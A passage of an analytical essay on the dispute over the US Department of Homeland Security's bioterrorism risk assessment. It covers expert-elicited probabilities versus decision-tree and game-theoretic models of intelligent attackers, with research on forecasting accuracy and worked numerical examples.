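The public record therefore contains one confirmed mathematical mistake. It had little effect on the published rankings, so it is weak support for the committee's claim that the results were corrupted.

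### The parallel analysis

DHS also defended its rankings by citing a simpler analysis, carried out alongside the event trees, that scored the agents against several criteria. It said this analysis confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities from the event trees. DHS complained that the committee had given the analysis only three sentences, although the 2006 report devoted 58 pages to it and the committee itself favoured methods from decision analysis.

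Outsiders cannot check the figure, because those pages are in the classified report and DHS did not explain in its public reply how it measured agreement. If 75 to 80 percent of the 28 agents fell into the same priority group in both analyses, six or seven agents did not. If DHS was comparing pairs of agents, the two analyses disagreed about the order of at least 75 of the 378 possible pairs.

The two analyses could also agree and both be wrong if they relied on the same experts' ratings of what terrorists prefer. The parallel analysis could not address the committee's main objection either, because scoring agents against several criteria doesn't model how an attacker responds to defences.

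DHS pointed out that secrecy also kept the committee's outside reviewers from reading the 2006 report, so they had to rely on the committee's description of it. This is a fair criticism of the review process, but the same secrecy prevents readers from checking several of the department's replies.

### The poll of seven experts

The department also looked for support from other specialists by commissioning a literature review from Ezell and von Winterfeldt and polling seven experts in risk and decision analysis. On 21 May 2008, the two men sent the results in a letter to Ralph Cicerone, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, and DHS published the letter.

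Five of the experts (John Garrick, Ralph Keeney, Robin Keller, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Henry Willis) agreed that PRA and event trees are useful tools for analysing terrorism risk. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using PRA alone. They wanted to keep PRA and add other methods, including many that the committee had suggested.

The poll shows that respected specialists did not regard PRA as obviously unsuitable for terrorism. Garrick's answer is particularly interesting because he also oversaw the independent review of the committee's report. But the experts may not have known the BTRA, and the letter says their answers were about PRA and event trees in general. They could have thought PRA useful and still found serious faults in the department's version.

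The definition of PRA also made agreement easier. In the literature review, Ezell and von Winterfeldt counted any probabilistic approach as PRA, including decision trees, and one of the committee's three proposed alternatives was a decision tree. The committee's members could therefore have agreed that PRA was useful without changing their main recommendation.

The poll wasn't independent either. The department paid for the literature review, and von Winterfeldt directed a research centre that DHS listed among its university centres of excellence. The letter summarises the answers but omits the questions, the replies and how the seven experts were chosen. The poll is good evidence that specialists disagreed, but not of which view most of them held.

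### The exchange in *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*

Five members of the committee argued their case in the journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism* in December 2008. The department had completed its second assessment by then, but Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes in it would alter the committee's findings. They asked the department to appoint a senior review panel, involve the people who would use the results, and develop models of intelligent adversaries.

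They illustrated the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that experts using the BTRA's method would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and aircraft as its weapon. Multiplying those probabilities by the number of deaths would have produced a very small number, so the risk would have seemed insignificant.

This argument against event trees is weak, because a PRA adds up the risks of all its scenarios, and many small risks can produce a large total. If there are 1,000 possible plots, each with a probability of 0.0001 in a given year and each capable of killing 3,000 people, then each contributes only 0.3 expected deaths, but together they contribute 300. A decision maker who looks at the whole curve of possible losses will also see about a 10% chance that a plot kills 3,000 people that year.

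Their other point is stronger. Terrorists look for a target that serves their aims rather than drawing one from a probability distribution, so an analyst who spreads probability evenly across a long list of targets may give too little to the most attractive one. But this depends on the probabilities chosen, since an expert who knows what the terrorists are looking for can put most of the probability on that target.

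Ezell and von Winterfeldt replied in the same journal in March 2009 with *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*. They repeated the two main points of their literature review, that PRA is useful for quantifying terrorism risk and that event trees help divide up the enormous number of possible attacks.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt described the committee as arguing that PRA was "not valuable" and that analysts needed alternatives such as decision trees. But the committee's final position was that the department should explore other models as well as event trees. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as PRA, because Ezell and von Winterfeldt included decision trees. The substantive disagreement was over whether experts could give a useful probability for an attacker's choice or whether analysts should calculate it.

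Both sides then moved the argument to the journal *Risk Analysis*. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) presented a model of the kind the committee had wanted. In 2010, Ezell and colleagues published a longer defence of PRA. Steven Bennett, one of the co-authors, had managed the BTRA for the department.

### What the department changed

In October 2008 the department posted its objections online beside the committee's report. DHS's *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008) promised that future assessments would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, which left the department to decide which ones qualified.

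By then DHS had made or planned several changes for the 2008 assessment. The table compares these changes with the recommendations, using DHS's descriptions from its technical review and attachments.

| Recommendation | The department's approach for 2008 |
|---|---|
| 2: calculate attackers' choices | Keep using experts' probabilities, but obtain them more formally and consult specialists in the psychology of terrorism |
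| 4: do not normalise | Report each agent's share of the total, using Pollock's method |
| 5: stop modelling repeated attacks | Ask intelligence analysts to estimate the number of successful attacks directly |
| 10: simplify the disease model | Consider SEIR models for all agents |
| 11: include other losses | Add indirect economic, environmental and agricultural losses |

DHS disputed four recommendations at length and had fully adopted only one of them, recommendation 11, which it had been working on before the final report appeared. It had planned and budgeted for work on decision-analysis models in the 2009 financial year, but for 2008 it still treated attackers' choices as inputs.

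In 2010 another National Research Council committee reviewed the department's whole approach to risk analysis, not just the BTRA. It found the basic framework of threat, vulnerability and consequence reasonable for organising information. But it found that none of the methods, except those for natural disasters, were yet adequate to support the department's decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable. This objection also applies to the 2008 committee's alternatives, since a model that calculates the attacker's best choice needs testing too, and there are few real attacks to test it against.

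In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether officials were using the department's assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It found that the assessments' influence on response plans varied widely, with some planners using them directly and others not at all. It recommended that the department give its staff more specific guidance on how to use them.

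## Can experts give a useful probability for an attacker's choice?

In their 2010 article, Ezell and colleagues defended asking experts how likely an attack is. Their argument starts from what a probability means. They also criticised models that calculate the attacker's best choice, but their case for experts' estimates does not depend on that criticism.

### Estimates that assume today's defences

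Ezell and colleagues treat a probability as a degree of belief, so every probability is conditional on what someone knows. An engineer's estimate of the chance that a pump will fail depends on the tests she has seen, and a specialist's estimate of the chance that a saboteur will attack the ferry terminal depends on the intelligence she has read. Ezell and colleagues see "no fundamental difference" between the two cases. Brown and Cox (2011) quote this claim to refute it in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

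In this argument, an attack probability assumes a baseline of stated defences, motives and capabilities at the time. If the defender adds guards, the baseline changes and the experts have to reassess. Their new estimate then accounts for how the attacker reacts to the guards.

This works in the saboteur example. With new guards at the terminal, the specialist's old figure of 0.9 for the terminal gave an expected loss of only $9.2 million. If she reassesses and gives the terminal 0.2 and the depot 0.8, the expected loss is 0.2 × $8 million + 0.8 × $20 million = $17.6 million. The new estimate also affects the next purchase. Guards at the depot would cut the expected loss from an attempt there by $15 million, so they appear to be worth $1.5 million under the old estimate and $12 million under the new one, although buying them would change the baseline again.

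So an event tree can account for an attacker who adapts, as long as someone asks the experts again for each set of defences. That is feasible for three or four sets. But if the government can adopt or reject each of ten measures, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible baselines. Even with only one rating per baseline for each of the BTRA's 28 agents, the experts would have to supply 28,672 ratings.

Ezell and colleagues also argue that experts find relative judgements easier than absolute ones. A specialist may not know whether the annual probability of an attack is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, but still think plan A is twice as likely as plan B, and B twice as likely as C, because of how hard each is to carry out. Those ratios give probabilities of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 if one of the three attacks occurs, though they have the same limitation as the department's normalised risks. An easy comparison can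 also be wrong, because the specialist may know a lot about technical difficulty but very little about how much the attackers care about it.

### What "serious possibility" meant in 1951

They also argue that numbers prevent misunderstanding. The best-known example comes from Sherman Kent, who served on the US government's Board of National Estimates. In March 1951 the board concluded that an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

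As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

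A gap that wide can change a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and would save $100 million if the attack came. It is worth buying if the probability is above 30%, so the board member who had 20% in mind should oppose it and the one who had 80% in mind should support it. Neither would have known from the text that they disagreed. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, also found much disagreement about other expressions, though there was general agreement about "probable" and some equivalents.

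Kent proposed a chart that tied five phrases to numbers. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points. His first version had eleven phrases, but he decided the intelligence was too inexact for such fine distinctions. Stating a number shows a reader what the analyst believes, but it doesn't make the belief more accurate.

### Three questions in one dispute

Critics and defenders of expert estimates have treated three questions as one: whether an attacker's choice can have a probability, whether experts can estimate that probability accurately, and whether the estimate is enough to choose defences by.

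Kent doubted that every choice can have a usable probability. He pointed out that some things are unknowable because the other government has not made up its mind. For important matters where the evidence could not support any odds, he wanted analysts to write only "possible". But if a probability is a degree of belief, analysts can assign one to an undecided choice, just as they can to a coin that nobody has tossed yet. Decisions also imply a probability even when analysts don't state one. An official who pays $5 million for guards that would prevent a $100 million loss is acting as if the probability of the attack were at least 5%.

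Brown and Cox mostly accept this. They wrote that the problem does not arise from using expert judgements of probability "per se", and that for a single decision maker, the usual logic for assigning a probability to any event seems impeccable. But they doubt that a defender who relies on advisers can always find one correct probability for what the attacker will do.

Whether an estimate is good enough for choosing defences depends partly on the decision. If guards cost $1 million and would save $50 million in an attack, they are worth hiring whenever the probability of an attack is above 2%. An expert who can only place that probability between 10% and 40% has still given the defender enough to justify hiring them. But Brown and Cox argue that even well-calibrated experts can mislead a defender if the attacker reads their assessment or learns something the experts don't know.

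The remaining question is whether experts' forecasts are accurate, which researchers can test by comparing them with what happened. Some sceptics think political events are unpredictable because of how the world works, while others blame the way people think. *Why prediction is pointless* (Jason Collins, 2016) takes this division from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. If either group is right, the forecasts should do badly on this test.

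### Did experts do worse than random guesses?

Brown and Cox claim that research has already shown that experts can't give a useful probability for an attacker's choice. They wrote that expert probabilities for what nations, combatants and political leaders will do "tend to be slightly less useful than purely random guesses", citing Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a later article on his work. According to Collins's summary, *Expert Political judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. Many questions had three possible outcomes, such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. Someone guessing at random would give each outcome a probability of one third.

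Tetlock's own account of the result differs from Brown and Cox's. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) write in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert was "only slightly more accurate than random guessing". Collins likewise reports that the experts did barely better than assigning every outcome an equal probability.

The source of the mistake may be a book review. Brown and Cox's reference names the book, but the web address they give belongs to *The New Yorker*, where Louis Menand reviewed it. In a passage reposted in *Experts make bad predictions* (Keenan, 2006), Menand writes that Tetlock scored his experts on two measures, and that on the first they did worse than if they had given every outcome an equal probability. The first measure was calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given a 10%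 chance happen 10% of the time. The second was discrimination, which is how well the experts gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't.

A random guesser who gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one outcome occurs each time and so exactly one third of the forecasts come true. Suppose an expert always gives her favourite outcome 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, and her favourite happens half the time. She is overconfident, so she is worse calibrated than the guesser. But she knows something the guesser doesn't, because her favourite happens more often than the one third expected by chance.

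The Brier score reflects both. To calculate it, an analyst subtracts each probability from 1 if the outcome happened and from 0 if it didn't, squares the differences and adds them up. Lower scores are better. The guesser always scores (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67. The expert scores 0.24 when her favourite happens and 1.04 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.64. She is slightly more accurate than the guesser, despite her poor calibration.

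So Brown and Cox overstated the result, but the correct version doesn't help DHS much. Simple rules that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and formal statistical models did better than everyone. Gardner and Tetlock also report that some experts had modest skill. These "foxes" used many kinds of information and were less sure of themselves. The "hedgehogs", who relied on one big idea, did worse than random guessing. Qualifications and access to classified information did not separate the two groups, which is a problem for DHS because it had stressed that senior intelligence analysts supplied its inputs.

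The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005) that Tetlock had tested experts on controversial questions rather than on what their fields agree about, so the results do not show that experts are overconfident about their core findings. This objection would help defend a microbiologist's estimate of how long a biological agent survives in storage. It gives less support to a guess about which target a terrorist group will choose, because that resembles the questions on which Tetlock's experts did badly.

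Tetlock has warned against using his book to dismiss experts. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he said that using it to justify ignoring experts on Brexit was "a somewhat dangerous misreading".

### How working intelligence analysts performed

Intelligence agencies seldom measure the accuracy of their forecasts, but a Canadian unit recorded enough for outsiders to measure it. From March 2005 to December 2011, 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa attached probabilities to forecasts in the internal versions of their reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared 1,514 of these forecasts with what happened. Two specialists from outside the unit judged the outcomes. Some forecasts concerned an adversary's choice. One gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide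 to launch an offensive war within six months.

For these yes-or-no forecasts, Mandel and Barnes squared only the error on the event itself, so a perfect score is still 0 but the worst possible is 1.

| Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Always the overall frequency of the events | 0.240 |
| The Canadian analysts | 0.074 |
| The same, adding forecasts with ambiguous outcomes | 0.090 |
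| The same, adding vaguely worded forecasts as 50% | 0.097 |

94% of the analysts' forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. Their probabilities accounted for 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. The analysts were also underconfident, since events they called likely happened more often than they predicted and events they called unlikely happened less often.

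The Canadian results are impressive, but Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubted that they were comparable with Tetlock's. His experts had done worst on long-range forecasts, often five or more years ahead, whereas 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. His experts were also anonymous, while the analysts had to defend their forecasts to their managers. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, the scores for near-certain forecasts that turn out right, and Tetlock and Mellers suspected that many of the questions were easy. The specialists had rated the questions' difficulty only after the events, when an outcome can seem more obvious than it was.

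*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by Mandel and Barnes, examined whether easy questions explained the good results. They extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and scored 2,013 of them after translating words such as "likely" into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, with some underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found no support for the easy-question explanation. For instance, forecasts highlighted as key judgements did as well as the rest.

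In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock criticised intelligence agencies for training analysts to avoid overconfidence while virtually ignoring underconfidence. Underconfidence makes estimates less informative, and the BTRA's very wide default distributions could also have this effect.

In the 2014 study, Mandel and Barnes scored unconditional forecasts, such as whether a country will go to war. Another 15% of the judgements in the reports, about 580, were conditional forecasts ("if X happens, then Y is likely"), which they did not score. A defender deciding whether to guard the terminal needs a conditional forecast of what the saboteur will do if the guards are there. If the defender then leaves the terminal unguarded, nobody finds out whether that forecast was right.

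### What the forecasting tournaments added

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led, won with forecasts from volunteers. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports on two years of the project's data, which include more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events.

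Some participants were consistently better than others, so luck can't explain all of the differences. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy, as did training in probabilistic reasoning and working in teams that discussed their reasons. These findings suggest improving the BTRA's elicitation by training the experts, letting them compare arguments and giving more weight to those with the best records.

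Tetlock and Mellers report that, over similar time frames, the project's best teams had Brier scores close to those of the Canadian analysts. They also cite a *Washington Post* column reporting that the tournament's best methods had produced more accurate forecasts than the US intelligence agencies. The column is weaker evidence than the published scores, but its claim fits Tetlock's earlier finding that the better forecasters were no more likely to have access to secrets.

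Subject knowledge may not be enough to forecast well either. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) cites evidence that practised forecasters on the Metaculus website outperformed infectious-disease modellers on several questions about the pandemic. An assessment that takes its probabilities from experts in biology or terrorism may therefore rely on people who understand the subject but have had little practice at forecasting.

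### Rare attacks and missing feedback

These results show that some people can forecast political decisions months ahead with useful accuracy, but the probabilities in the BTRA were mostly much lower than the ones these forecasters were tested on. The tournament's organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, as AI Impacts notes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The Canadian analysts used a scale with nothing between 0 and 10%. In the BTRA, the 25 agents outside the top three shared 20% of the selection probability, an average of 0.8% each. Good results in the tournament or on the Canadian scale therefore don't show that a forecaster can tell 0.8% from 0.08%.

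The Brier score also barely changes with such differences. Suppose the true annual probability of an attack is 1%. A forecaster who says 1% can expect a score of 0.0099, and one who says 0.1% can expect 0.00998. If the attack would cost $10 billion, the expected annual loss is $100 million on the first forecast and $10 million on the second, so the second forecast understates the case for spending by a factor of ten. Tetlock and Mellers made a similar point with hypothetical analysts whose only wrong forecast was about World War III.

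Mandel and Barnes unintentionally supplied an example. To correct the analysts' underconfidence, they fitted a formula that made every forecast more extreme, turning 10% into about 0.8%. They then rounded the results to the unit's own scale, which turned that 0.8% into 0. Calibration improved by nearly the same amount with or without the rounding, so the rounding did little harm for most of the unit's work. But for an attack that would cost $1 billion, it reduces the expected loss from about $8 million to zero.

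Waiting for more evidence takes too long. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, the chance of 20 years without one is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 0.1% a year, that chance is about 98%. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 45% after 20 years without an attack. Those years would be stronger evidence against a higher estimate such as 10% a year, which gives only a 12% chance of no attack in that time.

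Experts' probabilities for which agent an attacker would choose are even harder to check, because there is an outcome to compare them with only when somebody makes an attempt. At one attempt every ten years, collecting 20 outcomes would take two centuries, and the groups, defences and technology would all have changed by then. According to the COVID-19 study, the frequency and kind of feedback affect overconfidence. Weather forecasters, who are among the best-calibrated professionals, get clear feedback within days, while experts on bioterrorism get hardly any.

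A government could instead score its experts on related events that happen more often, such as arrests, failed plots and the targets of conventional attacks. A good record on these events would justify preferring one expert to another, because forecasting skill persists. But it would not show that the expert's 0.8% is right, since none of the Canadian or tournament results test whether skill at ordinary questions carries over to probabilities that small.

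Kent faced the same difficulty when officials demanded figures that nobody could estimate. His office once produced tables of how another country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. It called such figures "intelligence assumptions for planning" and overprinted the tables in red, in case someone separated them from the written warnings. An expert's probability for a very rare attack should have a similar label. Officials can still use it to see what a decision would cost or save if the assumption were true, then change the assumption to see whether they would decide differently.

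## Is it better to calculate the attacker's best choice?

The National Research Council's committee recommended that analysts calculate what an attacker will do from the attacker's aims, capabilities and knowledge, instead of asking experts. Analysts can repeat the calculation for each set of defences, so the prediction can change when the defences change.

Experts still estimate how likely each attack is to succeed, how much damage it would cause and what resources the attacker has. The calculation replaces only their estimates of which attack he will choose.

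### Guarding one terminal or two

Suppose analysts expect one attack next year, on either the North or South ferry terminal. An attempt at either has a 0.5 chance of success, and a successful attack would cost $400 million at North and $360 million at South. The expected loss from an attempt is therefore $200 million at North and $180 million at South. Guards cost $50 million per terminal and cut the chance of success to 0.1, which lowers the expected loss to $40 million at North or $36 million at South.

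Specialists give North a 0.7 probability of being the target and South 0.3. The table compares an event tree that keeps those probabilities fixed with a decision tree in which the attacker sees the guards and picks the target with the higher expected loss. All figures are in millions of dollars, and the totals include the cost of the guards.

| Guards at | Cost of guards | Expected loss, event tree | Total, event tree | Expected loss, decision tree | Total, decision tree |
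|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 194 | 194 | 200 | 200 |
| North | 50 | 82 | 132 | 180 | 230 |
| South | 50 | 150.8 | 200.8 | 200 | 250 |
| Both | 100 | 38.8 | 138.8 | 40 | 140 |

In the event tree, guards at North cut the expected loss by $112 million. If the attacker switches to South, the guards cut it by only $20 million, so switching removes 82% of the apparent benefit. An official using the event tree would guard only North and expect a total cost of $132 million. Against an attacker who switches, the total would be $230 million, which is worse than having no guards.

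The decision tree can also make a defence look better. Once North has guards, adding guards at South is worth $43.2 million in the event tree but $140 million in the decision tree. Guarding only one terminal wastes money against this attacker, but guarding both is the cheapest option in the table.

Ezell and colleagues propose that specialists reassess their probabilities for each row of the table. Specialists who did this could reach the same answers as the decision tree, which makes the adjustment automatically.

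### The committee's models

Of the three models that the committee proposed, Parnell's decision tree was the closest to the BTRA. According to the National Academies, analysts could build it by making four changes to the existing event tree:

- At each step where the attacker decides, take the branch with the highest expected damage.
- Give each chance event a single probability instead of a distribution.
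- Delete the steps for how often attacks begin and whether the attacker strikes again.
- End each path with a simple random model of the consequences.

The tree shows the attack from the terrorist's point of view, so American countermeasures appear as chance events. To test a new defence, the analyst changes the probabilities of those events and solves the tree again.

A decision tree of this kind shows what an attacker would do once he has decided to attack, but somebody still has to estimate how likely he is to decide that. The ferry example assumed that one attack would happen next year. If the chance of an attack were only 10%, guards at both terminals would save an expected $16 million instead of $160 million, which is less than their $100 million cost.

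Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, included the defender's spending in the calculation. In their model, the defender pays for a set of defences, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage using whatever it has already bought. In simplified form, the model calculates:

min over defences [ max over attacks [ min over responses (damage − reduction from the response) ] ]

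Their numerical example has three defensive measures, here called A, B and C, which cost 2, 3 and 5 units. The table shows the damage from three possible attacks before any response. The last two columns show the average damage, which an event tree would give if the attacks were equally likely, and the damage from the worst attack.

| Measures | Cost | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst |
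|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 7.3 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A and B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B and C | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 5 |

In the event tree, measure A lowers the average damage by more per unit of cost than any other option. But on its own it does nothing about attack 1, so an attacker who can see it chooses attack 1 and still does 10 units of damage. The best plan includes both A and B.

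Adding the defender's response after an attack makes the attacker's best choice less obvious. With measure B in place, the defender can prepare two responses. Response 1 reduces the damage from attacks 2 and 3 by one unit each, while response 2 reduces only the damage from attack 2, by two units. If the defender relies entirely on response 1, the attacker can do 7 units of damage with attack 2, and if the defender relies entirely on response 2, the attacker can do 7 with attack 3. Dividing the effort equally between the responses limits both attacks to 6.5. The attacker can also guarantee an expected 6.5 by choosing attack 2 or attack 3 with equal probability.

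The model has therefore produced attack probabilities, as the committee wanted. They describe a mixture of attacks that stops the defender from gaining by preparing for one attack in particular. They are not degrees of belief about a real group, and a group that simply prefers attack 3 would not follow them.

The model also needs a damage estimate for every combination of defences and attack. Brown and colleagues wrote that analysts who could not estimate risks in this detail had "no business doing risk analysis". With many possible measures, the model could need as many estimates as experts would have to supply if they reassessed every baseline. However, a computer can calculate many of the model's estimates from a smaller set of assumptions about each measure, though it can't correct those assumptions if they are wrong.

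Solving the full problem was also impractical. Brown and colleagues counted 18 stages in the BTRA, including the consequences, and said they could not handle even three stages of alternating all-or-nothing decisions. They suggested merging stages and allowing fractional choices, like the half-and-half mixture above. This simplification can overstate the damage the attacker can do, because it may ignore the order in which the two sides act. The order hardly matters for a roadblock that stops a truck whatever it is carrying, but it matters a great deal for a vaccine that works against only one agent, because a defender who has to use it before knowing the agent may choose the wrong vaccine.

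The committee also proposed a game-theoretic model, but nobody yet knew how long it would take to run on a realistic problem. The committee acknowledged that perhaps none of the three models would be adequate alone.

### Parnell, Smith and Moxley's model

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* models the attacker's and defender's choices as decisions. Parnell and colleagues called the model defender-attacker-defender because the defender acts before and after the attack. In the model, chance determines whether the attacker manages to carry out the attack, whether anyone detects it, and what the consequences are.

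An analyst solves a model like this by starting at the end and working backwards:

1. For each attack that the defender might detect, find the response that leaves the least damage.
2. Average over the chances that the attack fails, that nobody detects it in time, and that it does more or less damage than expected.
3. For each set of defences, find the attack with the highest average damage.
4. Choose the affordable set of defences for which that damage is lowest.

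Step 3 gives the baseline risk with the existing defences. Solving the model again with a new defence shows how much the risk falls after the attacker has adapted. In the ferry example, the baseline risk is $200 million, and guards at both terminals reduce it by $160 million.

The main conclusion, as Parnell put it in Newswise's press release *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, was that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can give a different ranking of risks and may underestimate the total. The ferry example shows both effects. After North gets guards, the event tree still attributes about a third of the expected loss to North, although the attacker no longer has any reason to go there. It also gives a total expected loss of $82 million, when the true figure is $180 million.

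But underestimation is partly built into the comparison. An event tree averages over the attacker's options, and an average can't be higher than the largest figure in it. If both methods use the same damage estimates, the event tree's total will therefore be equal to or lower than the decision tree's. The lower total is an error only if real attackers come close to choosing the most damaging option. If they often choose badly, the decision tree overestimates the risk instead.

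Parnell and colleagues demonstrated their model on a bioterrorism problem with hypothetical data, so their example could not settle which is the case. It shows that the choice of method can matter, but not how wrong the BTRA's real rankings were.

According to Newswise, they still thought PRA had an important role in assessing adversaries' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks. But they objected to using it for the attacker's decisions, and claimed that assessing the probabilities of those decisions "will not increase our security".

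### What if the attacker doesn't optimise?

Ezell and colleagues objected that such models assume the attacker knows the defences and the consequences of each attack, and that the analyst knows what the attacker wants. Real terrorists may misjudge the defences or the consequences, or care more about symbolism, revenge or using a familiar weapon than about the number of deaths.

The National Academies committee had limited evidence for its assumption about attackers' aims. It cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual to support the idea that al-Qaeda wanted to maximise the damage that the United States wanted to minimise, but conceded that other terrorists might have different priorities. The committee also recommended red-team exercises, partly to show how limited intelligence, unusual thinking and group dynamics affect which attacks people attempt. Those influences are hard to reconcile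 with a model in which the attacker always finds the best option.

Its better reply was that a mistake about the attacker's aims can't make the defender worse off than the calculation predicts. With guards at both terminals, the expected loss from an attempt is at most $40 million, whether the attacker wants to cause damage, settle a grudge or get publicity. This guarantee holds if the damage estimates are right and the analyst has listed every attack.

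However, a limit on losses doesn't guarantee that the money was well spent. Suppose the attacker has a grudge against the company that runs North and will attack it regardless of the guards. Guarding only North would give a total cost of $90 million, so the extra $50 million for guards at South would be wasted.

The same is true of an attacker who doesn't notice the guards. It seems reasonable to assume that he would notice a national vaccine stockpile, and Brown and colleagues intended their model for investments too large to hide from taxpayers. They also considered an attacker who sees these investments but knows nothing about the defender's ability to respond. He chooses according to the damage he expects, while the defender plans for the damage left after the response. In their example with measure B, he would choose attack 2, expecting 8 units of damage. A defender who anticipated this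 could use response 2 to reduce the damage to 6, compared with 6.5 against a fully informed attacker.

Whether it helps to keep defensive investments secret depends on the attacker. *More Options for Quantifying Deterrence and Reducing Critical Infrastructure Risk* used invented data on maritime facilities and found that hiding or publicising these investments may make no difference if the attacker has settled on one target instead of ranking several.

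The critics of the BTRA had already allowed for mistaken attackers in principle. In their 2008 article, Parnell and colleagues wrote that terrorists would select the best agent and target given the constraints "they perceive". An analyst can therefore use the attacker's beliefs to predict his choice and the defender's estimates to calculate the loss. This answers the objection that terrorists lack the department's casualty models, but somebody then has to find out what the terrorists believe.

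Ezell and colleagues also warned that planning for the worst attack could take money away from defending against smaller, likelier ones. Suppose small groups make ten attempts a year, with an expected loss of $5 million each, and a large organisation makes one attempt a century, with an expected loss of $1 billion. The small attacks cost $50 million a year on average and the large one costs $10 million. If the government can afford to halve the damage from only one of these threats, it will save an average of $25 million a year by defending against the small attacks, or $5 million by defending against the large one. An analyst who models only the most damaging attack would recommend defending against the large one.

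The committee accepted that optimising against the worst attack was very conservative and said that this was "what good management does". That policy is reasonable for a government that could not recover from the worst attack, but it is a judgement about how much risk to accept and doesn't follow from attackers being intelligent. An analyst can model intelligent attackers without assuming the worst, by giving the small groups and the large organisation separate aims, capabilities and rates of attack, then adding up the losses.

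### Calculating a probability instead of a single choice

If the attacker notices the guards at North and wants to do as much damage as possible, he will go to South. Otherwise, he will go to North, either because he hasn't noticed or because he doesn't care. Let p be the probability that he both notices and wants to maximise the damage. In millions of dollars, the total cost of guarding only North is then:

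50 + 180p + 40(1 − p) = 90 + 140p

Guarding both terminals costs $140 million in total whatever p is, so it is the better choice if p is above 50/140, or about 36%. An official who thinks p is between 50% and 90% doesn't need a more precise estimate. But if p might be between 20% and 60%, the decision depends on p, so assessing a probability about the attacker does help.

This is close to adversarial risk analysis, which Rios and Rios Insua applied to decisions about terrorist threats in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. Standard game theory often assumes common knowledge, meaning that both sides know the structure of the game, know that the other side knows it, and so on. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) points out that this assumption rarely holds in security, because adversaries hide information and try to mislead each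 other. Adversarial risk analysis is done only for the defender, who uses the structure of the game to predict the attacker's action while treating what the attacker wants and believes as uncertain.

In the ferry example, suppose analysts assign a 0.9 probability that the attacker wants to maximise damage and an independent 0.8 probability that he will notice any guards. With guards only at North, the probability that he attacks South is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With guards at both terminals or at neither, it is zero, because North then has the higher expected loss. The attack probability is an output that changes with the defences, as the committee wanted, but it also reflects uncertainty about the attacker, as Ezell and colleagues wanted.

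The experts now estimate the 0.9 and 0.8 instead of the choice of target. These figures may not be easier to estimate, but they are more useful for comparing defences because they stay the same in every row of the table, while a direct estimate of the target has to change from row to row. They may also be easier to check. For example, interviews with captured attackers could show whether they studied the guards, even if there have been too few attacks to test a forecast of the target.

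### The comparison on container screening

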